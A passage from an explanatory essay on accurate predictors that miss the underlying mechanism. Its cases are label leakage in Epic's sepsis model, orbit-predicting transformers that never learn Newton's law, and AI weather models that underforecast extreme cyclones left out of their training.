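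A higher threshold would indeed have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. They made up 7% of all septic patients, and the hospital would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of them.

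The difference in labels probably explains much of the gap between the two AUCs. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Dutta and colleagues cite a validation elsewhere in which Cull and colleagues identified sepsis by billing diagnosis codes and obtained an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The patients were different too, so the match is only suggestive.

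### How a score can follow a doctor's suspicion

A model with such inputs can score well without giving anyone a warning. It happens like this:

1. A doctor sees that a patient looks worse and suspects an infection. The reasons, such as the patient's colour or manner of speaking, may not appear in any field that the model uses.
2. The doctor orders a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, and then blood cultures and antibiotics.
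3. The orders enter the record. If they are among the model's inputs, the score rises at the next update, because similar orders accompanied sepsis in the training data.
4. Test results arrive, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and the record now has a time of onset.
5. An analyst later finds a high score before that time and counts it as a correct early prediction.

The doctor who received the alert learned nothing from it. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that doctors order cultures for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Take a "model" that gives a patient a score of 1 after a culture order and 0 before it. With ties counted as half, its AUC is

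0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

This predictor contains no information about the patient's body, yet its AUC is above the range that Epic reported. If the analyst uses only scores from before the first order, every patient has a score of 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. Unlike the failure of Flu Trends, it requires no change in the world. The correlation between orders and sepsis is real and may last for decades, but the orders come too late for the prediction to be useful. The correlation could also weaken if doctors trusted the alert enough to wait for it before ordering tests, because the score would then lose the inputs that used to raise it.

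### Cutting off the data at the first order

Kamran and colleagues ran the test suggested by the invented example on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to different points in the stay, using an alert threshold of 6.

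| Scores included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria, so the usual evaluation (middle row) credits the model for many predictions made after a clinician already suspected sepsis. In the bottom row, the AUC is slightly below chance. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis, 5%, is also about what random flagging would give, since 4.9% of the whole group had sepsis.

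The AUC of 0.87 is also misleading because patients with sepsis stayed in the hospital longer. Their median stay was 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so they had about three times as many chances to receive a high score.

The AUC was 0.61 for scores from before any order for fluids but 0.53 for scores from before a blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that her team suspects some of the model's input data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

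The AUC of Epic's model may also have fallen because less is known about a patient early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first sepsis-related order and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so lack of data may account for more than half of the fall in Epic's model. The rest is consistent with Epic's model depending on orders, although the two models also differed in other ways. The evidence that Epic's model gave no useful early warning at this hospital is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

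Studies of timing at other hospitals found similar results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis, so about half the alerts came too late to predict it.

An earlier model for reading chest X-rays also relied on the circumstances of care. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. The network could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly, and ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. On X-rays from a third system, the network's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In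 Lee found that networks for detecting COVID-19 also relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs. Testing at a new hospital exposes this kind of error, but it may not reveal that a sepsis model depends on doctors' orders, because doctors at the new hospital also order cultures when they suspect sepsis. Testing the model only on data recorded before doctors acted can reveal that dependence.

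### Twenty-two studies of Epic's tools

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, reviewed 22 published validation studies of Epic's predictive models, with over 2.3 million patients. They could combine results for five models, none of which had an average AUC above 0.79. For three of the five, including the sepsis model, the AUC range Epic reported lay entirely above the range the researchers found.

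Only three of the 22 studies concerned the sepsis model. Their pooled AUC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Two were the Michigan studies, which aren't independent because they used the same hospital and overlapping periods. The third covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. An average across such different hospitals is a poor guide to how well the model will work in any one of them.

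The pooled figure may also be too high. It includes the AUC of 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues, which counts predictions made after doctors had placed orders, but not their AUC of 0.47, which excludes those predictions.

Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. A spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that the call for local validation agrees with the company's own advice. The reply is accurate, but in August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version, while 95, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

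### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan team published its validation, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced the billing label with the Sepsis-3 definition. The inputs still include medications staff have given and procedures they have performed, as Dutta and colleagues report, so leakage is still possible.

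The best evidence that the new version is better comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each retrained the model. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the data cut off at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the septic patients it caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

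However, the alerts were live during the study, which could have inflated these figures. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help make the patient a case under Sepsis-3. The prediction would then help create its own label, a form of performativity. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis rate stayed close to its historical level at all four sites. This makes a large effect less likely, but the rate could stay the same even if the alerts changed which patients doctors tested.

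Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently, so that no clinician saw its scores. With Sepsis-3 as the label, the AUC did not fall when they used only predictions from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions from before the first lactate order. However, precision (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis), averaged over thresholds, rose under this restriction. This suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were compared, so the fall in AUC is hard to interpret.

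Part of the high AUC comes from easy comparisons, such as ranking a septic patient above one with a sprained ankle, which doctors can do without a model. In 68% of the visits in the Mass General Brigham data, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients who were admitted, the AUC was 0.75. The first Michigan studies covered only admitted patients, so they were a harder test of the old version. But the new version also beat the old one on the same patients, so the improvement is real.

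The way analysts count predictions can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). They first gave each patient one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

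This method requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin, which clinicians don't. It also discards false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. The team therefore repeated the analysis hour by hour, taking the highest score of the past two hours and checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When the team silenced further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alerts, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later correct alert.

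Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour window. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. The method may explain another part, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour since admission. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model can get a higher AUC when all hours are pooled simply by giving higher scores to new arrivals.

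Even in the favourable results, many alerts were false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at the four health systems had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different number of alerts.

### Simple rules and better models

Long before Epic's model, hospitals used rules that staff can apply without a computer. One of them, SIRS, raises an alarm when at least two of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count are abnormal. EHRIntelligence describes a 2023 comparison of the first version of Epic's model with SIRS and SOFA, a score for organ failure. At thresholds of 8 to 10, Epic's model had better specificity than the simple scores, meaning fewer false alarms among patients without sepsis, but it missed more true cases and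 flagged patients later. Clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the model's score reached those thresholds.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study had found its model the most accurate of the scores, and that most of its customers used lower thresholds, which give earlier alerts. Both points can be true, but lower thresholds also cause more false alarms, so a hospital that gets earlier alerts this way loses some of the specificity that put the model ahead of the other scores.

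Researchers have made a similar comparison for Epic's Deterioration Index, a separate model for patients who are getting worse for any reason. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic trained it on a combined outcome of death, transfer to intensive care and resuscitation. Staff decide on transfers, so this label too partly records how they responded. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared the index with other warning scores on 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, outperformed it. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning was 1 hour for Epic's index and 8 hours for NEWS. eCART, a machine learning model, performed best overall, with a median warning of 11 hours, so the comparison does not show that simple rules are better in general.

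Some sepsis models still perform well when they move to new hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke Health in North Carolina, on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of another organisation, Summa Health. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites. The data came from 2020 and 2021, so the model also performed well during a pandemic. However, emergency departments are a favourable setting. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

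An alert matters to patients if it improves their care, and a modest predictor might do that if it brings help sooner. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that used the Deterioration Index to call a hospital's rapid response team automatically. The alerts were associated with fewer deaths among inpatients and more calls to the team, but other differences in patients or care could also explain the association. Even if the system did save lives, the reason might be the automatic call rather than the score, and a system that used NEWS to make the same calls might have done as well.

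Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic Sepsis Model. Dutta and colleagues consider this before-and-after comparison highly open to bias, because Cull's team identified patients by billing codes. If the alert made staff more watchful, they may have diagnosed and coded more of the mild cases. That would lower the death rate among patients with the code even if the alert saved nobody.

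## A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Nobody can fully describe the mechanisms of illness, so explanations of the errors made by Flu Trends and the Epic Sepsis Model rely partly on inference. In a simulation, researchers write the mechanism themselves, so they can check whether an accurate predictor has learned it.

Planetary motion is a natural test case because astronomers could predict it before they could explain it. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force:

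F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also explains many things that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as tides and falling stones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law or only patterns like Kepler's.

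### Ten million solar systems

The training data came from simulations of 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star between half and five times as heavy as the Sun. For simplicity, the simulations included the star's pull on the planets but not the planets' pull on each other. The data were sequences of positions, recorded every week in half of the systems and every six months in the others. They did not include masses or velocities.

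The predictor was a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, with 109 million adjustable parameters. Its only task was to predict the next position from the earlier ones. A chatbot picks each piece of text from a fixed list of tokens, and this transformer picked coordinates the same way. Each axis ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance between the Earth and the Sun. The team divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token.

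On solar systems that were not in the training data, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a rule that repeats the last position, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead. An ordinary test on held-out cases would not reveal any problem with this model.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine a function completely, so any learning method has to fill the gaps somehow. The functions it tends to fill them with are its inductive bias. If the transformer had organised orbits by Newtonian quantities, it should extrapolate along those quantities when it learns a new task that depends on them. The inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

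1. Write down the true state at each point of each orbit. In Newtonian mechanics this consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity, six numbers in all.
2. Invent a quantity that is a weighted sum of the six numbers, and calculate it for 100 example sequences.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Repeat with new weights until there are 100 data sets and 100 fine-tuned copies.
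5. Have every copy make predictions for the same held-out sequences.
6. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of the positions.

There is no single correct way to extrapolate from 100 examples, so the probe does not score the copies for accuracy. It compares pairs of inputs. With m_D(x) for the prediction that the copy fine-tuned on data set D makes for input x, the score for a pair is

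I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]²

Two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same prediction for any invented quantity, so their score should be close to zero. Two orbits in very different states should get different predictions from most copies, so their score should be strongly negative. If the transformer extrapolated as the oracle does, a plot of its scores against the oracle's would follow a 45-degree line.

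The transformer's scores were far from that line. Its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five formulas for one force

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, a quantity that Newton's law defines. They used 1% of the true values as training data, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that only looked up the two most similar known states predicted the forces well.

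They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law that its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could use addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials, so it could express Newton's law. They ran it on five samples of predictions, each representing a different galaxy.

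| Sample | Formula found for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not even include the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law all five times.

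Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and test set, so a simpler explanation may be that the predictions followed no compact formula and the search found a different chance fit each time. Under either explanation, the transformer did not apply Newton's law.

A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, because heavy and light planets orbit a star in the same way, yet the force on a planet is proportional to its mass. This could make the test seem unfair, so the team included the true force at two points of every test orbit in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. The probe results were still poor, and the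 formula was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

### Enough of the board to move

The same team tested networks on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares. They trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games, and its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. They also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

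Different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only predicts moves gains little from telling such boards apart. The probe showed that all five types of network tested distinguished these boards less well than boards with different legal moves. On a scale from 0 (no distinction between different boards) to 1 (full distinction), the transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones.

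Even an incomplete picture of the board was useful. After further training to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had never learned to predict moves. Across the five types of network, those with better probe scores also tended to do better on new tasks of this kind.

### Tokens, noise and a shorter memory

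*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit transformer's failure to its tokens. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are unrelated symbols to the network, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

Researchers used a linear probe to test how well the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues had learned the coordinates of the bins. A linear probe searches for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that reproduces a known quantity, and an R² of 1 means the sum matches the quantity exactly. For the bin coordinates, R² was only about 0.86. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, and a network cannot calculate distances reliably without an accurate map.

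Using simple sine waves instead of orbits, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. In practice, with 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed markedly as the training set grew towards 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

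Liu and colleagues then dropped the tokens and gave the network plain coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had also tried coordinates, but these gave worse predictions than tokens because each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while still training the network to predict the true next position, which taught it to correct errors in its inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tried.

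Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law. The last change was to its context, the number of past positions it can use. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian mechanics needs only two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force on the planet divided by its mass. A network that receives only the last two positions must compute the acceleration to predict the next position well. A network that receives a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse showed that the first network computed the acceleration and the second fitted an ellipse.

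| Positions in context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

### Why the ellipse predicts better

The less mechanistic network was thus the more accurate predictor, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. If each position carries an independent error with variance σ², the term 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) has an error variance of 4σ² + σ² = 5σ², so calculating from two positions amplifies the noise. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages much of it out. Anyone who chose between the networks by accuracy on held-out orbits would choose the one that fits ellipses.

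For undisturbed orbits this is the right choice, because an ellipse follows exactly from Newton's law when a single planet circles a single star. The difference would matter after an intervention, such as a passing object knocking the planet into a new orbit of a familiar size and shape. The force law would still hold, so the network with a context of two would need only two positions on the new orbit to predict correctly again. At that point, the other network's context would still consist mostly of positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

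Their repair also solves an easier problem than the original. In their data every planet orbits a star of the same mass, so the network can store the strength of gravity as a constant. In the data of Vafa and colleagues the star's mass varies, and inferring it requires the planet's acceleration, which takes at least three positions to measure. The experiment therefore explains much of the original failure, but it does not show that a context of two positions would have prevented it.

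To use a linear probe, an analyst must know what to look for, which is easy with Newton's law but not with an undiscovered mechanism. A probe can also find a quantity in a network that does not use it correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with a controller that balances a pole on a cart by planning ahead in a simulator. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions, probes could still recover the true state perfectly, but the controller's performance fell.

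They also studied three systems that learn to control simple machines by compressing their observations into an internal state and predicting how it will change. They had each system predict its internal state many steps ahead, then compared the prediction with the state it computed from what actually happened. None of the systems solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. Some performed well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps, because other parts of the system compensated for the errors.

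### When training does recover the structure

The original orbit transformer was not given the general form of the mechanics, but networks do recover physical laws when researchers build it in. *SymTorch* (2026) describes networks that represent particles as points and the forces between them as links. Given simulated motion, these networks yielded the correct formulas for springs, electric charges and two kinds of repulsion. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) starts from Lagrangian mechanics, a reformulation of Newton's, and its network learned a force that arises only among three bodies at once, with an error of about 2%.

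Giving a transformer some of the physics produces mixed results. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated systems, again with 7,000 bins. One version had a second training target, the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along a true orbit. Two others predicted movements relative to the star, and one of these also had a component that compared the positions and motions of each pair of bodies. The table shows averages over three training runs, but the plain version's position error varied widely from run to run.

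| Version | Squared position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain, with angular momentum as a second target | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative movements | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative movements, with pairwise comparison | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The second target improved the plain version in both respects. But the most accurate version conserved angular momentum less well than two versions with larger errors. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater physical consistency here either, so a modeller who wants both has to measure them separately.

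Unlike networks trained on Othello, some networks learn more of the state than their task requires. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* studies small networks that predict the next step of a random walk on a grid, where the walk must end at a fixed point.

The 2026 paper reports that transformers and recurrent networks, an older design, predicted equally well but organised information differently. The transformers represented the walker's position even where it made no difference to the next step. The recurrent networks also represented it, but mixed in with other signals.

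*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained 45 transformers of only 4,051 parameters each on groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. For one set of symbols, they withheld from training the cases in which the cause comes after both effects. The networks could still infer the cause in those cases, though with too little confidence. When the researchers changed the internal quantity that tracked the cause, the predictions for both the cause and the other effect shifted roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. This shift shows that the network used the quantity, which a linear probe alone cannot show.

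There is also a mathematical guarantee for one training method. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a method that makes a network's summaries of successive observations as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian (bell-shaped). Suppose successive values of a hidden variable have a correlation of ρ, between 0 and 1. Split the network's summary into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1. The correlation between successive summaries is then

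w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Because ρ² and all higher powers are smaller than ρ, any nonlinear distortion lowers the total. The best summary therefore recovers the hidden variables, up to a rotation. The proof requires the variables to be Gaussian and to change independently. Klindt and colleagues also prove that no other distribution gives the same guarantee within the class of worlds they study. The proof does not apply to a planet's position and velocity, because each determines how the other changes.

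Without such conditions, a model that fits its data well can fail outside their range. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks that fill in missing entries in tables, using data from 316 physical equations. The networks generally outperformed conventional methods. But when they were given 200 exact points from a fading oscillation, the predictions of all four followed it within the sampled range and flattened out soon beyond it. This weakness matters for AI weather models when they forecast record-breaking events.

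### Questions that more orbits cannot answer

*Position* (McCormick, 2026) argues that the problem often lies in the data rather than the network. Scientists usually observe proxies for a mechanism, and many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same proxies. If two of these mechanisms imply different answers to a question, any method that must give a single answer has a worst-case error rate of at least one half, no matter how much more data of the same kind it receives.

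McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, they produced round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and gives each pea a 3/4 chance of being round and, separately, a 3/4 chance of being yellow. More peas from the same cross, however many, can't distinguish the theory from the rule. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant would, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

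In a simulation, McCormick trained neural networks to predict the offspring of such crosses. When the training data included the new cross and recorded which cross each pea came from, disagreement about the new cross among networks with nearly the best accuracy fell from 0.095 to 0.029.

The orbit experiment contains one question of this type. The masses of light planets can't be inferred from their paths, so simulating ten billion systems instead of ten million would not help determine them. But this doesn't explain the whole failure. Three successive positions are enough to estimate a planet's acceleration, which equals the star's pull per unit of the planet's mass. The data contained that information, but the transformer did not learn to use it as Newton's law requires.

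McCormick accepts that larger data sets can help if they add new environments, interventions or measurements. The training data of large language models include physics textbooks as well as observations, which does add something. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three such models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems and 2% of the true force strengths, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. Those models are no longer current, and the test did not ask them to apply a law they had read about. The other networks in these experiments were mostly small and trained for a single purpose, so their failures do not establish a limit on what frontier AI systems can learn.

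## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Weather forecasting tests learned predictors on a real system whose governing equations are known. A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which a computer produces by combining observations with an earlier forecast. The computer divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how wind, pressure and temperature in each cell will change over a short time step. It repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Simplified formulas approximate clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), uses cells about 9 km wide on 137 levels, and many researchers regard it as the best model of its kind.

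A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network fitted to past weather. The training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, takes 20 variables across the globe and outputs the same variables six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. A trained model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one, though it usually still needs a physics-based estimate of the starting state.

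The equations of motion have the same form in a storm of any strength. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't change when the weather breaks a historical record. But training determines M only where past weather supplies examples. A network that had learned the laws of motion from ordinary weather could apply them to an unprecedented storm, but accurate predictions don't prove that a network has learned those laws, as the orbit experiments showed.

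### Training without strong cyclones

One way to test how AI weather models handle record-breaking events is to remove extreme events from their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using the model FourCastNet and ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones with lower air pressure at the centre are stronger, so the team removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This roughly corresponds to removing storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-category scale.

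They made five training sets and trained five networks on each, each with different random starting parameters. They tested the networks on all 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, a threshold roughly equivalent to Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
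|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with no strong cyclones in it | About the same |
| All strong cyclones (also a quarter of the data) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Likewise for storms in that basin |

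In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. In almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on complete data, Lee reached Category 5, although about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee first weakened and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Nothing in the output of these networks indicated a problem, and anyone relying on it would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

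The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones showed some skill until about that threshold, and then their predicted intensification slowed sharply. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range of their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The networks trained on a random three-quarters of the data did well, so the smaller training set can't explain the failure.

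The networks' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these examples did not help them forecast tropical cyclones with similarly low pressures. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing water vapour. The two kinds also have different winds at the same pressure.

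Examples of the same mechanism in another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the fully trained ones on 3 of the 13 storms tested in that region. They could instead have learned separate rules for each ocean, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location. The remaining gap may simply reflect a shortage of examples, since leaving out the Western Pacific cyclones removed about half of the samples with strong cyclones.

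Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relationship that holds in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward force from the pressure gradient, with g for gravity, Z for the height of a surface of constant pressure and r for the distance from the centre. It balances the outward forces on air circling at speed V, where f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this equation. The forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The fully trained networks therefore forecast Category 5 storms better without representing the physics more accurately. Adding the equation to the training target might not help the other networks forecast these storms, because they lacked examples of storms that strong.

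### Why the global scores barely changed

All versions were similarly accurate for global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also forecast the paths of Category 5 storms about equally well, because the large-scale winds that steer these storms are not unusual.

The global score hides the failure because cyclones cover so little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 0.5% for the share of grid points in global climate simulations occupied by cyclones of any strength. If the squared error at those points starts out average and then doubles, the global mean rises by only 0.5%. Category 5 storms cover a small fraction of that area. Errors on rare storms also have little influence on the parameters during training, which may be one reason why even the fully trained networks made the strongest storms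 too weak.

Sun and colleagues tested one early model and one kind of event, because training 25 networks from scratch takes a lot of computing power. They expect newer models to have the same weakness, since those models learn in much the same way.

### A quarter of a million local records

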